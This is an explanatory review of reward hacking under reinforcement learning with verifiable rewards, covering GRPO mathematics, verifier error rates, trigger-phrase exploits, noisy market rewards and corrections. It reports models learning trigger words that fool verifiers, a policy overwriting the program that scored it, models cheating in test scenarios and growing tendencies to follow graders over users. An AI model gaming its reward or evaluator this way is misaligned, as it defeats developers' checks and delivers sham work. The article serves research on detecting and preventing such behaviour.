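# Reward hacking and verifiable rewards in reinforcement learning for stochastic domains

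## Verifiable rewards, reward hacking and random outcomes

Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and trains the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check. A program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, or runs a language model's code against a set of tests. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes its scores from a second neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, explains that RLVR spread because the reward takes little compute and needs no human labels, and because researchers widely assumed that a model could hardly game it.

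Mathematics and coding suit RLVR because a correct answer passes every time. Markets and forecasting are harder because outcomes depend partly on chance. A program can calculate exactly what an investment earned, but a foolish investment can earn more than a sensible one. Training on such results raises two problems that researchers often conflate. A model may find ways to raise its score without doing what its designers wanted, and the score itself may reflect luck.

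### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. Each training step starts with a prompt, such as a competition mathematics problem. The policy samples several complete responses, known as rollouts. Because sampling is random, some rollouts may reach the right answer while others go wrong. A verifier, the program or model that checks rollouts, extracts each final answer, compares it with the reference and returns a reward, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The update then changes the policy's parameters to make higher-scoring rollouts more probable and lower-scoring ones less so. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the first model sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step, for a total of more than five million rollouts over 10,400 steps.

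How strongly the update reinforces a rollout depends on its advantage, meaning how much better it scored than some baseline. An earlier algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a separate network to predict the reward and uses that prediction as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped the extra network. Its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same prompt:

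$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

If two of eight rollouts are correct, the rewards are two ones and six zeros. Their mean is 0.25, their variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and their standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages sum to zero.

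More generally, if a share $p$ of the group is correct, the correct rollouts get an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and the wrong ones $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A lone success among eight gets +2.65, while each success in a group with seven gets only +0.38. Rare successes therefore have a large influence on the update, and *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that this makes the update noisy, because it rests on very few samples, often just one. When all eight rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that dividing by the standard deviation also makes models overconfident when their answers are probabilities.

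The formula is usually used with two restraints on how much the policy changes. Clipping limits how much a single update can raise the objective by changing a response's probability. The KL penalty lowers the objective as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself.

In its basic form, GRPO uses an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result, so every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the rollout receives the same advantage. If a rollout makes two mistakes that cancel out and reaches the right answer, the tokens in both mistakes receive +1.73, like all the others. A process reward depends on how the policy got to the result. *DeepSeekMath* also tried this version, using a second model to score the end of each reasoning step. A token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that ended at or after it. This method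 requires the second model's scores to be right.

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant. Its verifier gave a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and its roughly 30,000 prompts covered school-level word problems, competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints. Training still used PPO. The gains were modest. On the word problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter model's score stayed at 93.5%.

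*DeepSeek-R1* made the method famous a few months later. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a base model and trained with GRPO, without first studying human-written solutions. Its accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward came from fixed rules for correctness and format. DeepSeek's researchers kept neural reward models out of this stage because they had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. Exact checking is now used far beyond school competitions. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified a 17-million-line proof of that 1859 conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

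### The gap between the reward and the goal

Even an exact check covers only what someone wrote it to cover. Lean's core program certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement but, as Gupta and Joshi note, not that the statement captures the problem people had in mind. Any training reward has the same limit. It is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true reward, which is the quantity the designer wants to raise. Reward hacking means raising the proxy while the true reward stalls or falls.

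The formal source for the idea is Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average under one reward function, and $J_2(\pi)$ for what it earns under another. The pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

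If $J_1$ is the proxy reward and $J_2$ is the true reward, moving from policy $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like progress in training because $J_1$ rises, but $J_2$ falls.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning the attic earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists among the robot's fixed cleaning plans, so the proxy is safe to optimise even though it is incomplete.

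Safe omissions of this kind are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy can choose among actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant. Practically every imperfect proxy is therefore hackable under their definition. This establishes only that a harmful path exists, and training may never take it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what an engineer would want to detect. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earned.

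Reward hacking can occur without random outcomes. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied ways to make models solve mathematics problems in fewer words. One existing method adds a length term to the reward for a correct answer. When a model was trained with that reward, its responses shortened sharply and the reward kept rising, but the model fell back on reciting memorised answers. It scored 63.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, compared with 78.2% for the same starting model trained on correctness alone. The answer key was sound and the marking involved no chance, but the length term made the reward differ from what the researchers wanted, and the policy learned to exploit that difference. A verifier that accepts wrong answers creates a similar problem.

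*Tulu 3* reports a milder version of this problem. With a weaker KL penalty, the model drifted further from its starting point, and its average score across all benchmarks typically fell.

### When the result depends on chance

A stochastic domain is one where the same decision in the same situation can lead to different results by chance. The observed reward then has two parts:

$$r = r^* + \xi$$

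The first part, $r^*$, is the expected value of the decision, or the average reward it would earn if the same situation could play out many times. The second part, $\xi$, is noise. It is the difference between what happened and that average, so its average is zero by construction. For a mathematics problem with a sound answer key, $\xi$ is always zero, since the same answer gets the same mark on every attempt. For a share purchase, $\xi$ may be much larger than $r^*$, and nobody observes the two separately.

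*Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation for a language model that picks stocks, with the return in excess of a market index as the reward. The paper describes $r^*$ as the value that the model's reasoning justifies, which is a stronger reading than the equation supports. Suppose two rollouts buy the same shares on the same day, one after a careful study of the news and the other on a guess. They have the same expected value and will earn the same return. An outcome reward would score them equally even in a market without noise, so rewarding the reasoning requires some additional measurement.

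This kind of noise also differs from verifier error. Gupta and Joshi's survey discusses checks that return the wrong verdict, for example by rejecting "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". In a market, the check can be flawless because the prices are public and the arithmetic is simple, so anyone can recompute the return and get the same number.

The word "verifiable" covers both the claim that the reported result is accurate and the claim that the result shows the decision was good. In arithmetic, the first claim implies the second, at least for the final answer, because if the checker is right that the answer matches the key, the answer is correct. A market return can be verified about as reliably as anything can be, but it is only weak evidence that the decision behind it was good.

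An invented example shows how weakly a single outcome indicates a portfolio's quality. Suppose half of all portfolios are good, with an expected excess return of +1% over ten days, and half are bad, with −1%. Suppose also that the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A good portfolio then beats the index about 58% of the time and a bad one about 42% of the time. Learning that a portfolio beat the index should therefore raise the probability that it is good from 50% to about 58%. More careful bookkeeping cannot improve on that figure, because the uncertainty comes from noise in the returns themselves.

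*Alpha-R1* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to the choice of trading signals, describes financial rewards as "verifiable yet noisy", and Sun and colleagues use almost the same words. Rewards in forecasting are also verifiable but noisy. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains models on whether predicted events took place, but a forecaster who gave a 70% chance to an event that did not happen may still have made the best possible forecast.

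### Is overfitting to luck a form of reward hacking?

Papers on financial trading use the term "reward hacking" for different problems. Sun and colleagues write that noisy returns cause ordinary reinforcement learning to "degenerate into reward hacking", by which they mean that the model memorises the shares that did well during training and makes up reasons for buying them. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model agents in finance, names reward hacking together with simulator overfitting, and refers to policies that exploit flaws in the backtester, the program that replays historical prices, or in its assumptions about trading costs. If a backtester charges too little per trade, a policy that trades constantly will look profitable there and lose money in a real account. This is reward hacking in the strict sense, because the apparent profit comes from the backtester's error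 and not from luck.

Memorised luck fits the strict definition less easily. Skalse and colleagues rank policies by their expected reward and allow the reward itself to be random. Noise that averages zero and is drawn afresh on every trial leaves each policy's expected reward unchanged, so the noisy and clean rewards give the same ranking. Such noise can make learning slow and erratic, but it does not create the difference between proxy and goal that a strict hack requires.

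In market training, however, the noise is seldom redrawn, because a trading policy learns from one historical record with a single random outcome for each date. *Trade-R1* pairs each trading day with 15 investment styles and samples 8 rollouts for each pairing, so 120 rollouts face the same realised prices. If a share jumped that fortnight by chance, every rollout that picked it collects the gain each time training uses that date. The average return over the record and the expected return on future dates are therefore different functions of the policy. A policy that has memorised the lucky share scores higher on the record but earns nothing extra in the future, or earns less if that share has crowded out a better one. Using the return on a fixed record as the proxy therefore creates the gap between proxy and true objective that the strict definition requires.

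From here on, realised return is the proxy in a market and expected future return is the true reward. Reward hacking means that training raises realised return while expected future return stalls or falls, whether the policy has found a flaw in the simulator or memorised a run of luck. A single fortunate trade or a good month is only luck unless training has made the policy seek out whatever produced it. These cases are hard to tell apart because expected future return is not in any data set. Researchers can only estimate it from dates that the policy has not seen, and the returns on those dates are also noisy.

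## How training finds and reinforces errors in a reward

A policy can begin to exploit its verifier by accident. Suppose it attempts a hard problem eight times and gets every answer wrong, but one response has a feature that makes the verifier accept it. That response gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0, which GRPO converts to advantages of +2.65 and −0.38. With a sound verifier, all eight would have scored 0 and the policy would have learned nothing from the problem. Instead, the update makes everything in the accepted response more probable, including the feature that triggered the false pass. If that feature fits other problems too, as a stock phrase or a layout would, more rollouts in later batches will contain it, and they will also pass.

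The feature then displaces honest attempts. Suppose honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, while responses with the feature always pass and make up 5% of rollouts. The overall pass rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 24%, and the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.427. In a large group, every accepted response gets an advantage of 0.76 / 0.427, or about +1.78, whether or not it is honest. Honest wrong answers get −0.56, and honest attempts average −0.09, so on balance the update pushes the policy away from trying to solve the problem. When 90% of rollouts contain the feature, honest attempts average −2.65. Once every rollout in a group passes, all the advantages are zero, and the reward provides no signal to return to honest attempts.

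One proof shows that GRPO raises a policy's success rate above its starting level. Gupta and Joshi note that this proof holds for any pass-or-fail reward, so it applies to false passes as much as to real ones. But an error can spread this way only if the policy can reproduce it, and many verifier errors are closer to accidents.

### How random errors weaken the signal

The false positive rate, $\rho_+$, is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts. The false negative rate, $\rho_-$, is the share of correct responses that it rejects. Errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and on nothing else about the question or the response. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong response then earns $\rho_+$ on average and a correct one earns $1-\rho_-$. One formula covers both cases:

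$$E[r \mid c] = \rho_+ + (1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-)\,c$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If a share $p$ of responses is correct, that mean is $\rho_+ + (1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,p$ on average. The leading $\rho_+$ cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

$$E[r \mid c] - E[r] = J\,(c - p), \qquad J = 1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-.$$

A perfect verifier would give $c - p$, so random errors multiply the learning signal by $J$, which statisticians call Youden's index. $J$ is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

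If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, $J$ = 0.7. On a problem that the policy solves a quarter of the time, correct answers earn 0.8 on average, wrong answers earn 0.1, and the overall mean is 0.275. Correct answers are then 0.525 above the mean and wrong answers 0.175 below it, which is 70% of the 0.75 and 0.25 that a perfect verifier would give. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which lowers this ratio slightly further. The average advantages are +1.18 for correct answers and −0.39 for wrong ones, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under a perfect verifier.

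Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this result into an equation for the whole course of training. Let $w$ be the probability that the policy gives a wrong response, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Then

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2.$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether accuracy rises or falls. If $J$ is above zero, accuracy climbs towards 100%. If it is zero, training has no systematic effect, and if it is below zero, accuracy falls towards zero. As long as $J$ is positive, more noise slows learning, sometimes greatly, but doesn't change the accuracy that training approaches. With a perfect verifier, the last errors shrink in proportion to $1/t^2$, so cutting them to a hundredth takes about ten times as many steps. If the verifier rejects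 some correct answers, the errors shrink only as $1/t$, and the same cut takes about a hundred times as many steps.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by corrupting the rewards used to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. Accuracy also varied with the mix of errors at the same $J$. According to Gupta and Joshi, at $J$ = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 after training with uncorrupted rewards.

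The equation also leaves out the KL penalty's pull towards the starting model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that with this penalty noise lowers the final accuracy, however long training lasts. In their analysis, the policy settles where

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{J}{\beta\sigma}\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the starting accuracy and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Consider a policy that starts at 20% and receives a flipped reward 40% of the time, so that $J$ = 0.2. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the formula gives a final accuracy of about 94%, compared with nearly 100% for clean rewards. With $\beta$ = 1, it gives 27% compared with 68%. Noise that hardly matters in one training set-up can therefore be expensive in another.

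### Experiments with random errors

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with PPO and no KL penalty. For a random 40% of questions, they reversed the reward of every rollout, giving wrong answers 1 and right answers 0. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. Training failed at 50%, where $J$ is zero, as the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a lower flip rate of 30%, although $J$ was still 0.4.

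In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the Qwen model for using phrases typical of careful reasoning. Its score peaked at 70.21%. They conclude that training mostly draws out reasoning that the model learned earlier. This benchmark is also a weak test of the model's noise tolerance, since a reward with no check on correctness recovered nearly all of the gain. The phrase reward eventually failed because the model kept revisiting its reasoning, often after it had found the answer, until it ran out of space to state one.

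Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran similar tests on short Python problems, where the reward was the share of unit tests that a program passed. They reversed the results for whole groups of rollouts and drew new errors each time a problem appeared. The average score of Qwen3 8B stayed within 1 percentage point of clean training at flip rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20% flips, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The score dropped substantially at a flip rate of 40%.

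Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If that happens with probability $q$, the average advantage is $(1-2q)$ times the clean one, so it keeps the correct sign for any $q$ below one half. Flipping the rewards of individual rollouts did more damage. At a flip rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole-group flips and 0.900 for clean rewards, although the 0.864 is based on only two runs. Normalisation within each group probably explains part of the difference. When all eight rollouts in a group fail, flipping all eight rewards leaves every advantage at zero, but flipping just one makes a wrong answer the group's only success, with an advantage of +2.65.

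### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the question or the response. A policy may learn to produce or avoid that property, so the error rate can change during training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors of both types in a verifier for decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained each model for 500 steps, then measured its accuracy on 500 new questions with a perfect verifier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

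| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No error | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| A random half of wrong answers pass | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| A random half of correct answers fail | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Answers within 10% of the true value pass | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Any response containing "Certainly" passes | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Any response containing "python" passes | 0.6 | 2.0 |

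Random verifier errors lowered Qwen's score by a few points, although OLMo lost more than 13 when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. Errors tied to a single keyword lowered Qwen's score from 85.6% to 0.6%, far below where it started. The $J$ analysis, which is based on average error rates, would predict a stall at worst. The keyword verifier never rejected a correct answer, so its false negative rate was zero and $J$ could not fall below zero.

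The outcome depended on what the model wrote along with the trigger. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this association with conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would have given the rollouts containing the trigger. It is positive if responses with the trigger are better than average and negative if they are worse.

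They then trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. "To the result" appeared in 12.1% of the starting model's responses and had a conditional advantage of +0.27. The model learned to use it everywhere and levelled off at 68% accuracy, because its responses then passed whether or not their sums were right. "Reason step by" was about as common, at 12.8%, but had a conditional advantage of −0.13. That model ended up repeating its instructions, with 2% accuracy. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. The phrase died out before spreading, and accuracy reached 89%. The initial error rates in these runs were all far below the 50% rate of random errors that did Qwen so little harm.

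The policy also has to produce a trigger sometimes for training to reinforce it. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with a model already trained to follow instructions, the model never produced the word, and training went as it would have with a correct verifier. The trigger must work reliably too. When the "python" error fired 80% of the time, the Qwen model began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps, and at 50% neither model exploited the error. This is probably because doing the arithmetic can eventually pass more than 80% of the time, and so bring more reward than an unreliable trigger. In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted by allowing errors on only one side of the true answer. The verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained models did worse.

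Even a very high rate of systematic false negatives did less harm than the "python" trigger. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the false negative rate started close to 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than with a sound verifier.

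### What real checkers get wrong

When programs that compare an answer with a key make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers, which is safer than accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports that on mathematics at least 99% of the answers these programs accept are correct, but they recognise only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and these had usually been rejected because of their language, formatting or notation. Acceptance rates also depend heavily on configuration. Four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers rewritten in equivalent forms.

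Unit tests more often pass bad work, because a short list of tests cannot cover every input. An audit of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, found that on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, a patch known to be wrong passed the tests. Adding tests does not always solve the problem. When language models wrote the tests for such repairs, 61.9% of the tests wrongly rejected the reference solution. Language models that act as judges also have weaknesses, some of which a policy can trigger with very short responses.

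Training a model with unit tests that accept some incorrect programs does not necessarily make it much worse on new tasks. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained pairs of small coding models on the same 250 tasks and changed only the tests used to compute the reward. One model in each pair was trained with the original tests, about three per task, and the other with a separate set of about 105 per task. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On held-out tasks, however, the models trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap.

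Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the weak tests and failed the strong ones. About 48% were truly wrong. The false passes were present from the first steps, did not increase, and included many wrong programs that the untrained model already produced. This suggests that training had found no general trick. A faulty program that passes the tests for one task is little help on another, unlike a keyword that works on every question. The models had about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for 400 steps, so larger models or longer runs could behave differently.

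Coding policies exploit their reward more successfully when they can change the test environment. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Wu and Tang in which the policy could overwrite the program that scored it. The policy stopped trying after its early attempts failed, but it later succeeded. By the end, 99.9% of one model's rollouts exploited the evaluator, and the model solved 1.2% of the problems. This exploitation emerged most readily when the policy rarely succeeded honestly. Models can also learn reward hacking from training data. Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the models began hacking within 100 steps of the reinforcement learning that followed.

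### Wrong answer keys

An answer key can be wrong even when answers are compared with it exactly. Earlier work had reported that models learn well from entirely incorrect labels. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked the data set behind one such claim and found that 16.4% of its supposedly wrong answers were right. After removing those, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answer keys made up entirely of the model's own mistakes. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on clean data, and no better than a model rewarded only for using the required answer format.

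Errors of this type tend to match mistakes the model already makes. During training the model earned 149% more reward from the bad keys than from the good ones, because it was repeating answers it already favoured. It also explored less, and when given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than before training. A good average can hide this damage, as the $J$ formula shows. On a question with a wrong key, the verifier rejects every correct answer, so the false negative rate is 1 and $J$ equals $-\rho_+$. Training on that question can't teach the policy anything useful about the answer, and it reinforces the wrong answer whenever a rollout matches the bad key.

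Zhu and Kang found the same pattern with ordinary human mistakes. They checked 600 examples from a data set for translating questions into database queries and corrected the 372 that contained errors. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected versions.

These results seem to contradict the claim that an imperfect verifier is good enough. Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflict to a difference between flips that are unrelated to an answer's content and wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes. The measured losses are also closer than the titles suggest. Lv and colleagues lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 when they reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Zhu and Kang lost a little over 3 points when half of the keys were wrong. The first loss looked small because Lv and colleagues compared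 it with a gain of about 70 points over the untrained model, while Zhu and Kang compared their result with what clean data would have achieved. A developer deciding whether to pay for better labels needs the comparison with clean data.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues (2025) raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points for correct ones, even though a reward assigned by coin toss has a $J$ of zero and so should not improve a model consistently. Gupta and Joshi add that Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and that the gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME problems, which are newer than the model.

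Researchers disagree about why a random reward can improve a model. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping, the cap on each update, which they think favours responses that the model was already likely to produce. A second group suspects that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Others argue that the clipping effect is too small to explain the improvement, and that strong models benefit because they produce few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

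Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, argue that none of the three explanations is complete. They used two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main training on web text and one from slightly later, after training had moved to a more selective mix of data. Both versions trained on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. On responses written by the later version, that version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since the responses and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the models. The test problems were synthetic, so leaked answers cannot account for the whole gain. Masked fine-tuning, which involves no reinforcement learning and hence no clipping, produced a similar ranking of the versions.

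Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the instruction to solve a mathematics problem remained, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. They suggest that the prompt triggers habits the model already has, and that random updates sometimes strengthen a useful one. The averages support this better than the best runs do, because choosing the best of 32 runs requires knowledge of correct answers, which the reward lacked. An improvement after RLVR is therefore not enough to show that the verifier supplied useful information, but a comparison with random rewards can test whether it did.

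### Correcting the learning signal

If the error rates are known, a simple formula removes the bias that random errors cause. Replace the observed reward $r$ with

$$\tilde r = \frac{r - \rho_+}{J}.$$

In the earlier example, with $\rho_+$ = 0.1 and $J$ = 0.7, the corrected reward is about 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a fail. Correct answers pass 80% of the time, so their average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1. The average for wrong answers is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, or 0. The correction works only on average, and the corrected reward gets noisier as $J$ shrinks. When 40% of passes and fails are flipped, each pass counts as 3 and each fail as −2. The correction must also come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

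El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from data and gained up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on code by correcting for them. Cai and colleagues (2025) developed a version of the correction that needs only the false negative rate. Gupta and Joshi report that training with this version scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 for uncorrected training, when the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats.

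These methods assume a single error rate for all correct responses and a single rate for all wrong ones, and wrong answer keys break that assumption. Zhu and Kang gave Cai and colleagues' method the true error rate of a data set in which half the keys were wrong, and it did not consistently beat ordinary GRPO. Four other modifications of the algorithm did no better, and all five finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind training on clean data. When an error is exploitable, the false positive rate can also climb from a few per cent to nearly 100% as the policy learns to trigger it, so an estimate made before training would soon be useless. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against such an error.

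Occasional access to a perfect verifier helps more. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth training step, most runs that had plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required a perfect check on every second step. In most of these runs, the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work.

### Learning to please the grader

A policy that had learned to work out what its grader rewards could exploit many faulty verifiers, whereas a trigger phrase works against one. Recent models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, ran 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and found cheating in 0.8% of runs by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of reinforcement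 learning.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, instead compared versions of a single model, OpenAI's o3, from several stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often. This is more direct evidence that the tendency grew during training, though it comes from one run.

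*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical account of how such traits spread. A trick that works in one environment gets no reward in the others, while a habit of seeking reward can increase reward in all of them. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, training on more varied environments will favour the general habit.

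## How luck enters the training signal

A verifier can report every result correctly and still reward bad decisions when results depend partly on chance. The previous section's error rates apply here too, with good decisions in place of correct answers. Suppose a trader's good decisions make a profit 55% of the time and bad ones 50% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a profit and 0 for a loss. The false positive rate is 0.50 because half of the bad decisions earn the reward, and the false negative rate is 0.45 because 45% of the good ones don't. *J*, the factor by which random errors scale the learning signal, is 1 − 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based mathematics checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a *J* of about 0.90.

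Rad and colleagues show that under GRPO the average advantage of good responses exceeds that of bad ones by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If half of all responses are good, $\sigma$ is close to 0.5 for both the mathematics checker and the trader, so the gap is about 1.80 for the checker and 0.10 for the trader. Individual advantages vary around these averages, and GRPO scales their overall standard deviation to 1 in both cases. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the trader needs about 18², or roughly 320, times as many samples to detect its 18 times smaller gap as reliably.

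The true ratio is probably higher, because much of the scatter in the mathematics case comes from the difference between right and wrong answers, which is the signal. Separating a 55% success rate from a 50% one by two standard errors takes about 800 results of each kind. Each result also needs its own random draw, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but impossible in a historical record.

### Why noise should only slow learning

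There is a good argument that luck makes training expensive but does not corrupt it. A basic policy-gradient update takes each reward, subtracts a baseline $b$, and multiplies the difference by a vector $S$ that points towards making the rollout more probable. If the reward is the expected value of the decision plus noise, $r = r^* + \xi$, the average update is

$$E[(r-b)S] = E[(r^*-b)S] + E[\xi S] = E[(r^*-b)S].$$

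The noise term vanishes because $\xi$ averages to zero for every decision the policy might make. Over enough fresh results, noisy rewards therefore push the policy in the same direction as clean ones. Rad and colleagues describe this kind of noise as affecting the "rate, not fate" of learning. A policy also cannot learn to produce fresh luck on purpose, unlike the keyword errors in the previous section.

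The argument is correct under its assumptions, though a KL penalty already weakens it. With a *J* of 0.05, the formula from El Mansouri and colleagues implies that a trader who starts with 50% good decisions will settle at about 73% if the penalty's weight is 0.1, however long training lasts. A weight of 0.01 would let the policy get close to 100%, but also drift further from its starting point while learning from a very faint signal.

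GRPO's usual formula also departs from the argument because it divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on the same random results, so noise that averages to zero in the reward may not average to zero in the update. For probability forecasts, *Uncalibrated Reasoning* found that subtracting the mean without this division leaves the update approximately unbiased. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast events, proves that the distortion disappears only if the standard deviation is the same whichever outcome occurs. Otherwise, the division can make a forecast too confident, too cautious, or skewed towards one of the possible outcomes.

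The argument also assumes that luck is drawn anew for each update, which is often untrue when training on real events. It further assumes that the policy learns from losses as well as wins, which is untrue of some popular methods.

### One outcome, many updates

A historical record holds one outcome for each date, so buying a share that rose by luck is rewarded every time training returns to that date. Over 100 updates with fresh results, the signal from skill grows a hundredfold, while the noise from luck partly cancels and grows only tenfold. Over 100 updates on the same result, both grow a hundredfold, so the ratio of signal to noise is no better than after one update. Sampling more rollouts for the same date averages out the randomness in the policy's choices but not the luck in the prices, because every rollout faces the same prices.

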